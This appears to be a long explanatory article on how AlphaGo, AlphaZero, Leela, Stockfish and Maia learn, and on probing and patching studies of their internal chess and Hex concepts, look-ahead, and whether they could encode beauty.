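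Human habits also remained in AlphaGo's self-play data. To produce each position, the imitation policy played from the start of the game to a randomly chosen point, and the program then made one random legal move. The program recorded the resulting position, and the stronger policy played on from there to determine the result. The value network thus learned mostly from positions that a human-like player had helped to create.

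During a game, AlphaGo's search used the imitation policy to suggest moves. This worked better than using the stronger policy, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves, as Silver and colleagues suggest. The search also averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game simulated by a small policy, which had learned from 8 million human positions. The search's evaluations therefore depended on human play, even though the value network's training targets came from self-play.

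### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with random weights and gave the program only the rules and the board. A single network produced both the policy and the value, and search became part of the training.

In each position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded how often the search visited each move. It chose a move based on these counts and stored the position, the visit proportions and the eventual winner. The network then trained on samples of this data, and the improved network guided the next games. Search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, so the policy can learn from the visit proportions. The value function learns from the games' final results.

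Backgammon's dice made TD-Gammon play varied games, but Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero needed artificial randomness. It chose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probabilities proportional to how often its search had visited each option. It also added noise to the policy at the start of each search so that even unlikely moves had some chance of being tried.

Training minimises one combined loss:

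*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term, (*z* − *v*)², is the squared error of the value. If the network outputs 0.3 and the player to move wins, this term is 0.49.

The second term, called cross-entropy, compares the network's probability *p*<sub>*a*</sub> for each move *a* with the proportion π<sub>*a*</sub> from the search. Suppose the search gives three moves 70, 20 and 10 percent of its visits, and the network gives them probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. With natural logarithms, the term is about 1.39. It falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the network's probabilities match the search proportions.

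The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by a small constant *c*, here 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The term favors simplicity in the network's weights, but it does not directly reward simple positions or economical wins.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it discovered several standard human corner sequences, but later played new variations more often. It also learned human concepts such as good shape. The developers call one of its games after 70 hours of training "beautifully balanced", though the loss function doesn't measure beauty or balance.

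Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games and tested both networks on games between professionals.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-play network was better at predicting who would win. The second result comes from the paper's table of errors, although its main text reports the opposite. The human-trained network had some disadvantages, because it learned from amateurs and its training put a reduced weight on the value error. Even so, a network can judge human positions well without having seen any human games.

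AlphaZero applied nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It kept the joint loss but counted a draw as 0, so the value became an expected result instead of a probability of winning. It also updated a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced the network that generated its games only when a new version won at least 55 percent of a test match. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered the twelve most popular human openings in self-play and played each of them often. Human players had presumably liked these openings at least partly because they were effective.

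### Leela and Stockfish up to 2026

Leela Chess Zero is an open project that uses AlphaZero's method. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that its policy trains on the proportion of search visits each move received. The value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and trains on the final result of the game.

Training pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies of the three results in similar positions. For the ten games in the earlier example, the best output is 60 percent wins, 10 percent draws and 30 percent losses. AlphaZero's single output would be 0.3, the same as for a group with three wins, seven draws and no losses. Leela's probabilities would differ between the two groups, but its network learns them only from game results.

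Leela's training data comes from self-play, but not every network has to generate its own. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) explains that contributors often train additional networks on the project's existing games. Monroe and colleagues likewise used recorded self-play to train Chessformer, a network design that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. It added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

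The 2016 version of Stockfish, which predated its adoption of neural networks, evaluated positions by adding up hand-designed features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Its developers set the weights of these features through manual and automatic tuning. Human ideas about good positions therefore went directly into the evaluation, including any that came from taste, although the developers kept adjusting the program to win more games.

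Stockfish now uses an NNUE, or efficiently updatable neural network. The network is small and can reuse most of its calculation from one position to the next, because a move changes only a few squares. This lets Stockfish combine a learned evaluation with a very fast search. The developers trained the network for version 14 on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish itself. For Stockfish 18, they had more than 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, used hundreds of billions and gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. The developers also removed a second, smaller network and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns.

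A network trained on another network's scores learns the average score of similar positions, just as a network trained on results learns the average result. Stockfish's network is trained on Leela's scores, so it compresses evaluations that Leela learned largely from self-play, and it can reproduce Leela's errors. People still choose which inputs and network designs to try, but they keep the ones that win more games.

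### Maia and the prediction of human moves

Maia is a family of networks trained to play like people. The original 2020 Maia had a separate network for each range of ratings, and Maia-2 replaced them with one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. They used blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes, and sampled them so that weak and strong players had equal weight. They left out moves made with very little time left.

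On a test set of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 predicted the human move 57.1 percent of the time. The previous best system reached 55.9 percent, using search and more than four times as many parameters. A perfect score is impossible because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

Maia-3 represents a rating as a mixture of two learned descriptions, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5,000. A rating of 1,500 is 70 percent the first and 30 percent the second. The network also predicts the result of the game, so it estimates the value of a position under the policy of players with particular ratings. In the Saavedra study, its predicted chance of a White win should rise with White's rating, because stronger players are more likely to find the promotion to a rook, even though the position's game-theoretic value stays the same.

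*UniMaia* (2026) uses written prompts to adjust which moves a trained chess policy chooses. A user could ask such a system for a style of play, such as "elegant", but its response would depend on how its training data connected that word with moves.

### Where human taste could enter

A policy trained on human moves learns players' habits regardless of how they arose. Most of the masters in de Groot's demonstration, for example, chose the more elegant of the available checkmates. If players did the same in nine games out of ten, a policy network trained on those games would learn to give the elegant checkmate a probability of about 90 percent and the plain one about 10 percent, whereas a value function would give +1 after either move.

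Researchers could look for taste in a human-trained policy by taking positions in which two moves have the same game-theoretic value and checking which move the policy gives a higher probability. But a preference could have other causes. One move may be easier to see, more familiar from books, or safer for a person who might make a mistake later. Taste would be a convincing explanation only if the preference remained after researchers accounted for these causes.

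Blitz leaves players little time to look for a prettier win, so Maia-3's data may reflect less of their taste than a collection of slow tournament games would. Players also study with engines now, so recent human games include preferences that people learned from machines.

Training on human results rewards a value function for predicting who wins, not for recognizing beauty, so the function learns players' taste only where that taste helps the prediction. A network that learns to rate good shape in Go highly, because good shape helps to win, will partly agree with players' taste. But if players are so fond of sacrifices that they make unsound ones, positions after such sacrifices will have poor results in the data, and the network will learn to rate them lower.

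AlphaGo learned from both human games and self-play. Human games influenced which positions its value network trained on and which moves its search considered first. The version that played the celebrated move 37 against Lee Sedol had a similar design, so human taste could have influenced its play somewhat, though not through the game results used to train its value network.

Self-play from random weights uses no records of human games. AlphaZero's developers still chose the rules, the network design and the loss, but the loss doesn't favour surprise or economy, or even include Samuel's small bonus for winning quickly. If AlphaZero rates beautiful positions highly, it can't have copied the preference from human players. A more likely explanation is the link Humble drew between beauty and effective play.

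## What probes find inside game-playing networks

The loss function determines what a network's outputs should predict, but not how the network computes them. A network trained only on game results could still carry information about pins, weak kings or even elegance in its activations if that information helped it predict the winner. Researchers have trained probes to look for human concepts inside chess and Hex networks and have found many. They chose most of these concepts for their connection with good play, so the findings are only indirect evidence about beauty.

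### Three meanings of "encodes"

People who report that a network encodes king safety may mean that a probe can read it from the activations, that the network uses it, or that the network's play depends on it.

A successful probe shows only that the information is readable. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the outputs change as expected. If weakening the signal for an exposed white king raises the network's value for White, the network was using that signal to evaluate the position.

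The program's play might still not depend on the king-safety signal. If the signal only raises the program's evaluation from 0.30 to 0.31, the program will probably choose the same move, especially after search. Its play depends on king safety if it would choose different moves without that information. Watching its moves isn't enough to establish this, because the program may protect its king for another reason, such as a learned habit of castling early.

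### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers label a large set of positions according to whether a concept is present. They run the positions through the network without changing its weights and record the activations at one layer. Then they fit a weighted sum of those activations to the labels and test it on new positions. If the concept is either present or absent, the probe's output is a probability:

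*g* = σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The *z*'s are the network's activations, and the *w*'s and *b* belong to the probe. For example, a probe for pins on a layer with only two activations might have weights 1.5 and −1 and *b* = −0.5. Activations of 2 and 1 give a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so the probe predicts a pin. Activations of 0.5 and 2 give a sum of −1.75 and a probability of 0.15, so it predicts no pin.

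Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute a pin from the locations of the pieces, so its success wouldn't show that the network represents the pin. Even a simple probe needs controls, because a layer of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can fit many patterns by chance.

| Control | What the researchers do | What a high score would mean |
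|---|---|---|
| Input | Train the probe on the raw position | The concept was easy to read before the network did anything |
| Untrained network | Train the probe on a network with random weights | The network's training was not needed |
| Random labels | Replace the concept with random values | The probe can fit anything |
| Scrambled board | Move every cell's contents to a fixed random place | The probe doesn't need the structure of the game |

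McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used the input, the untrained network and random labels as controls. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in their Hex study *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used scrambled boards. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones. A probe that scores 95 percent on real boards and 70 percent on scrambled ones has a selectivity of 25 points.

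A network cannot add information about a position. The placement of the pieces already determines whether a knight is pinned, for example, and training can only make this easier to read with a simple calculation such as a weighted sum. A network therefore encodes a concept to some degree, and there is no probe score at which the concept definitely counts as present.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

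McGrath's team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tracked a chess version of AlphaZero through a million training steps of self-play. They probed it for the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-designed evaluation function, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, as well as Stockfish's total score and 116 concepts they wrote themselves. They took the positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive, although AlphaZero had never trained on human games.

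The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. They scored each probe on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a concept that is either present or absent, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 75 percent accuracy scores 0.5. For a graded concept, the score is *r*², the share of the concept's variation that the probe explains.

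The longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, gives more detail about individual concepts.

| Concept | How well probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | *r*² above 0.75 by layer 10, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Whether the player can capture the queen | Improves over the early layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Improves throughout the network |
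| Stockfish's scores for threats and material | Peak in an early layer, then fall |
| Number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Poor in every layer |

Many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps, then improved rapidly. Within the trained network, most reached their best score by about layer 10. A concept that fades in later layers may be an intermediate result that the network no longer uses, or the network may still represent it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The low scores for pawns may also come partly from a penalty that pushed most of each probe's weights to zero, which makes it hard to detect anything spread over many squares.

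In twelve of the positions with the largest errors, the probe for Stockfish's total score was far too favourable to White. In all twelve, Black's queen could be captured in the middle of an exchange. Shannon warned against trusting an estimate in this situation. McGrath and colleagues take the errors as a hint that AlphaZero's network looks a little way ahead, because its search can stop halfway through an exchange and Stockfish's doesn't.

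A separate test related the concepts to AlphaZero's value output. It used the concepts themselves, as calculated from the position, and combined them into a prediction of the network's value *v*:

*v̂* = tanh(*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*)

One probe predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the differences in piece counts alone. It multiplied each difference by a fitted weight and applied the function tanh to the sum. Tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1 and is also the last step in AlphaZero's own value calculation. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps, the fitted weights were close to the conventional values of the pieces, so it had learned roughly what each piece is worth from wins and losses alone.

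Of six broader Stockfish concepts used together to predict AlphaZero's evaluation, material and space were the first to help, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had weights clearly different from zero only after 8,000 steps, and those weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps. Imbalance, an adjustment for the mix of pieces on each side, ended up with almost no weight. The weights describe what AlphaZero's evaluation resembles, but they don't show that the network calculates it from these concepts, since a different quantity that rises and falls with king safety would produce a similar weight.

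Kramnik, who compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results, described much the same progression. At 16,000 training steps, the network misjudged material. By 64,000 steps it had improved mainly at judging king safety, and by 128,000 it was much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

Different training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, many experts consider two of Black's third moves equally good. Four AlphaZero networks trained from different random starting points gave one of them, a knight move, probabilities of 5.5, 92.8, 88.9 and 7.7 percent. Such a firm preference between equally good moves, which would look like taste in a person, seems to depend on chance events early in AlphaZero's training.

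McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without labels, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. Their list of concepts therefore covers only part of what the network computes.

### Wasted moves in Hex

Lovering and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests to find out whether a network acts on what it encodes. They studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board, and nine patterns that players learn from guides to the game. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. There are no captures or draws.

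The simplest pattern is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. Filling either cell would connect the pieces, so they are hard to cut, like diagonal stones in Go. Other patterns mark cells that nobody should fill. A dead cell can't affect the result, whichever player occupies it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per pattern. The boards without the pattern had the same numbers of pieces in different places. For the behaviour tests, they built 100 boards on which the program would win if it answered an attack on the pattern correctly and lose if it didn't. For dead and captured cells, they checked whether the program avoided filling them as it played on against itself.

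By the end of training, the probes could detect the connecting patterns well, and the program could use all of them to win. The probes detected dead and captured cells less reliably, and the program still made moves that could not affect the game in 25 percent of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move when the result stays the same.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to elegance. Players can prove that filling a dead cell is pointless, and someone who values economy would avoid it even in a won game. The program's training rewarded only the result, with nothing like Samuel's bonus for quick wins, so it had little reason to learn to avoid such moves.

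The program's behaviour generally began to improve before the probes' scores did. Search seems to find the useful moves first, and the network then learns to imitate the search. But the study didn't alter any activations, so it can't show that the information the probes detected produced the winning moves. In every test of a connecting pattern, the opponent was also about to complete a winning chain, so a program that had only learned to block such chains could have passed without recognising the pattern.

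### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and Lovering could find only concepts they had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players might not have. They represented each concept as a list of weights *v*, one for each activation in a layer. The weighted sum of the activations *z*, written *v*·*z*, measures how strongly a position shows the concept.

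AlphaZero's search supplied the examples. From a starting position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that the search preferred (+) and an inferior line that it had also explored (−). They then looked for the smallest set of weights that satisfied

*v*·*z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v*·*z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*

Here "smallest" means that the absolute values of the weights have the lowest sum. The concept had to be at least as strong all along the preferred line as along the inferior one. When the concept was something that the preferred line avoids, they reversed the inequality.

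This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues looked for advanced concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of the network, one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of a concept's example positions. After training on some of the examples, the earlier version had to improve on others it hadn't seen, and by more than it would after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

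Schut and colleagues also filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept if the activation patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced the concept's weights more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

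Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts without being told what those concepts were. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

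| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for a total gain of 11 puzzles spread over the concepts in this way, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than their standard error implies.

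Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have improved by learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped test this, but there wasn't one. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The experiment makes it plausible that people can learn something from AlphaZero's internal concepts, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain came from these particular concepts.

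Schut and colleagues use the word "beautiful" for two of the plans that illustrate one concept. In one of them, the grandmaster chose to put White's bishop on e3 at once. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and has the better position afterward only because Black's pawn is on h6; White would be losing if it were still on h7.

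By Levitt and Friedgood's definitions, this plan has both paradox and depth. The grandmasters praised other ideas in the study as "clever" and "very nice". The method selected useful plans that are unusual in human play and that even a strong version of AlphaZero could miss. Experts often admire such plans, but beauty was not a selection criterion. The researchers also chose which examples to print. To connect the concept's weights with beauty, they would need to show that, among plans that are equally strong and unfamiliar, *v*·*z* is higher for those that people find more beautiful.

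### Newer work on chess networks

Several recent studies use sparse features, which don't require researchers to choose concepts in advance. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), a study of a network trained on Othello, compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which find such features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any moment. Researchers then look at the positions where a feature is active and try to name it. This method could in principle find a feature for beauty, even if nobody had labelled any positions as beautiful.

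In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to a Leela Chess Zero network. They tested their labels for the features against exact rules. One feature was active exactly where the player had a pawn. Another seemed to mark squares from which the opponent's queen threatened immediate checkmate. That rule held for 67 percent of the feature's activations, but the feature was active in only 10 percent of the cases the rule covered.

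The network also had one feature for positions it evaluated above 0.8 and another for those below −0.8. If the beautiful positions in a data set are mostly wins, a probe for beauty could do well by using a signal like this, without detecting beauty itself.

To find out which features the network uses, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how the probability of a move changed. In one position White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. They traced the low probability of the checkmate to features that put too much weight on a defensive problem involving the pawn on g2.

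Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves at a given rating, provides the clearest evidence that a network can encode a concept without using it to choose a move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. They trained probes for 172 concepts at each of 11 rating levels, and the average accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly varied with the rating. When Maia-2 imitates a weak player who overlooks a threat, probes can still detect the threat in its activations.

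They then tried to get better moves out of the network while it was set to imitate players rated below 1,200.

| Change to the network | Best move predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Strengthen randomly chosen features | 16.3% |
| Strengthen features related to the relevant concept | 42.7% |
| Retrain the final layer for the relevant concept | 82.8% |

The relevant features improved the moves far more than random features did, which is good evidence that the network's choices depend on them. The result for the final layer is harder to interpret because Jiao and colleagues trained that layer on the best moves, so it learned a new way to use the activations. This shows that the activations contained enough information to find good moves, but not that the original network used that information in the same way.

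Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), are more doubtful about how far networks share human concepts. They adapted Schut's method to a large network that plays without search and tested six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knights on secure advanced squares. Their best probes reached 77 to 86 percent accuracy on ordinary chess positions but only 71 to 77 percent on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to 50 to 65 percent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers represent chess in an "alien" way.

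These results don't require such a strong conclusion. McGrath and colleagues also saw concepts fade in later layers, and a network may stop representing a concept in a form probes can detect once it has used it. The drop on Chess960 could come from the probes, which were trained on ordinary positions. There were also only 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe had the lowest accuracy, which often happens when there is too little training data.

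### The concepts concern strength

The concepts in these studies come from theories of how to win. Stockfish's programmers wrote its evaluation terms to choose good moves. The Hex patterns show players which connections are safe and which cells to ignore. Jiao's 172 concepts cover control of squares, the safety of the king and queen, tactics, and the structure of the position. Schut and colleagues didn't start from human concepts, but they kept only concepts that helped another network find AlphaZero's moves.

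Some of these concepts contribute to beautiful play. A study may depend on a pin, and a brilliant attack needs an unsafe king. But pins and unsafe kings are also common in dull games, so a network can encode them without encoding beauty.

None of these studies reports a probe for beauty, elegance or brilliance. One likely reason is that the labels are hard to collect. A short program can mark every pin in 100,000 positions, but only people can judge beauty, and Iqbal's comparison of judges covered just 145 problems. Written comments on games could provide more labels. McGrath and colleagues cite research on Go programs that took its concepts from players' annotations. Annotators call moves beautiful, but they also use the word for moves that are merely strong or surprising.

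### Designing a probe for beauty

A probe for beauty would need labels for whole move-sets, in Levitt and Friedgood's sense, rather than for single positions. Researchers could adapt Schut's method, which compares two sequences of positions. They could show experienced players two solutions, as Margulies did, and ask which is more beautiful. They would then look for weights that give the preferred solution a higher average score, and test those weights on new pairs.

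Beautiful solutions differ from plain ones in many ways besides beauty, so a probe can classify them well without detecting beauty. Suppose 80 percent of the beautiful solutions in a collection contain a sacrifice but only 20 percent of the plain ones do. With equal numbers of each, a probe that detects only sacrifices would classify 80 percent of them correctly. If each beautiful solution were instead paired with a plain one so that both contained a sacrifice or neither did, the same probe would score 50 percent, no better than guessing.

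| What to hold constant | How to match the pairs | What the probe might otherwise read |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Same game-theoretic value and similar raw probabilities of a win, draw and loss | Who is winning |
| Difficulty | Similar share of players at a given rating find the solution | Whether the right move is hard to see |
| Sacrifice | Both solutions give up the same material, or neither gives up any | The presence of a sacrifice |
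| Length and number of pieces | Same number of moves and a similar amount of material | How simple the position is |
| Origin | Both from compositions, or both from competitive games | Whether someone composed the position |

Réti's study shows why paired positions should have the same evaluation. The study is a draw with White to move, but White loses if Black moves first. A probe could tell these two positions apart by their values, without carrying any information about beauty, even though every piece stands on the same square. A better partner for the study would be another drawn ending with two kings and two pawns, in which White also has only one saving move at each turn but the king's route has no double purpose.

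Matching on too many properties can also remove part of the beauty being studied. Levitt and Friedgood count paradox as part of beauty, and paradox often takes the form of a sacrifice or a move that is hard to find. Humble holds that beauty can't be separated from effective play. If researchers hold all of these things constant and the probe fails, the network may still encode most of what people mean by beauty. They should therefore report results with and without the matching, and fit a simple model that uses only the evaluation, the difficulty and the other matched properties. To show that the activations carry anything more, the probe would have to beat this model and pass the usual controls with raw input, untrained networks and random labels.

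The raters' disagreements limit the score a probe can reach. If each rater independently picks the more popular solution in a pair 85 percent of the time, two raters will agree on about 75 percent of the pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). Even a probe that always picked the more popular solution would match a single rater only 85 percent of the time.

The choice of network also affects how to interpret a probe's result. If a probe succeeded on Maia but failed on AlphaZero, the information would probably have come from human games. Success on both would suggest that it comes from chess itself. Using an engine's outputs to predict which moves people call brilliant is a separate task, because it doesn't involve reading the network's activations.

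If the probe succeeded, researchers could test whether the network uses the information. They would take positions with two equally good moves, one of which people find more beautiful, and strengthen the pattern of activations that the probe reads. If the network uses that pattern, the policy should shift towards the more beautiful move by more than it does when they strengthen random patterns. The change would have to be small, because a large one can push the activations outside their normal range and disrupt the later layers. The experiment would also need several separately trained networks, since AlphaZero's preferences in the Ruy Lopez varied so much from run to run. If the value output rose along with the policy's preference, the probe would probably have found a signal for winning rather than for beauty.

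## Look-ahead, surprising sacrifices and misjudged positions

Many admired moves look bad until the continuation is clear. A queen sacrifice gives up nine points in Shannon's count, and the gain may come several moves later. An engine can find this gain by search, so experiments without search reveal more about the network, which must then choose a move in a single calculation from the current position. It might recognise a typical sacrifice from its training, or it might compute some of the later moves internally.

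### Future moves inside Leela's policy network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of later moves inside Leela's policy network. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Without search, its rating on Lichess is above 2,600.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line. To find positions that simple rules of thumb would not solve, they discarded every puzzle that a weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those the main network failed, leaving about 22,500. This selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 percent in the original set, often because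 the opponent was capturing a sacrificed piece. The evidence for look-ahead was also stronger in these puzzles.

In one example, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network takes the checkmate into account when it chooses the knight move, its activations for h4 should matter, although neither the knight nor the pawn goes there. They tested this by activation patching:

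1. Make an altered copy of the position by adding, removing or moving one piece. Keep it only if the change greatly affects the main network's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run the main network on the altered position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish, and measure how far the probability *p* of the correct move falls.

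They repeated this for every square and layer, and measured the fall in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. In the example, the altered square mattered most in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer and g6 in a late one.

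The network passes information between squares through attention heads. Each head calculates 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which control how much each square receives from every other. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the single weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

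Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as the lines along which a rook can travel. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's destination, which in the example would hide what the rook would attack once it reached h4. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they used for this test.

Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination. Given the first move's destination, the probe scored every other square by combining the network's activations at the two squares, then chose the square with the highest score. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights. The 92 percent applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have one best line.

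*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* presents these results as signs of a learned algorithm. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the term "look-ahead" fuzzy and interprets the evidence differently. The importance of h4 doesn't prove that the network works through the moves in order, because a network that had learned the knight sacrifice and the rook checkmate as a single pattern would also need information from that square. But the heads for different pieces seem to do similar work across thousands of varied puzzles, which is hard to explain if the network memorised a pattern for each puzzle.

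Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This look-ahead varied greatly between positions. The network therefore seems to have some access to the continuations that justify sacrifices, but not a search procedure that it applies to every position.

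### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues used the same network to study puzzles that it gets wrong. To see which move it favours at each stage, they removed the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the normal policy output. The resulting players' ratings rise with depth, from 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network, whose layers are numbered 0 to 14. In one puzzle, the policy first favours queen moves, then captures and checks, and settles on the winning knight sacrifice only near the last layer.

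In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in an inner layer but falls behind another move in a later one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and found them in every Leela network they checked. In one, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate on the player's next turn.

| Stage | Probability of the queen sacrifice | Probability of a queen retreat |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
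| After layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| After layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| After layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using much the same filters as the earlier study. They also required the network to find the player's later moves once the first had been made. The solution includes a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of these puzzles. In 68.3 percent, the network instead chooses a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

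Look-ahead still seems to work in these puzzles. Patching the third move's destination has a large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Probes identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

An inner layer could still favour the right move for a crude reason. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9 percent of the forgotten solutions begin with one. The queen sacrifice in the table is itself a capture and already had a probability of 45.7 percent after the first layer. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still led just before the final layer. When they set to zero the one attention weight that links the third move's destination to the first's, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of the puzzles, compared with only 9.8 percent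 when they instead zeroed the same head's other 4,095 weights. They regard 29.9 percent as a minimum, since the information can also take other routes. Look-ahead therefore contributes to many of the inner solutions, though perhaps not all.

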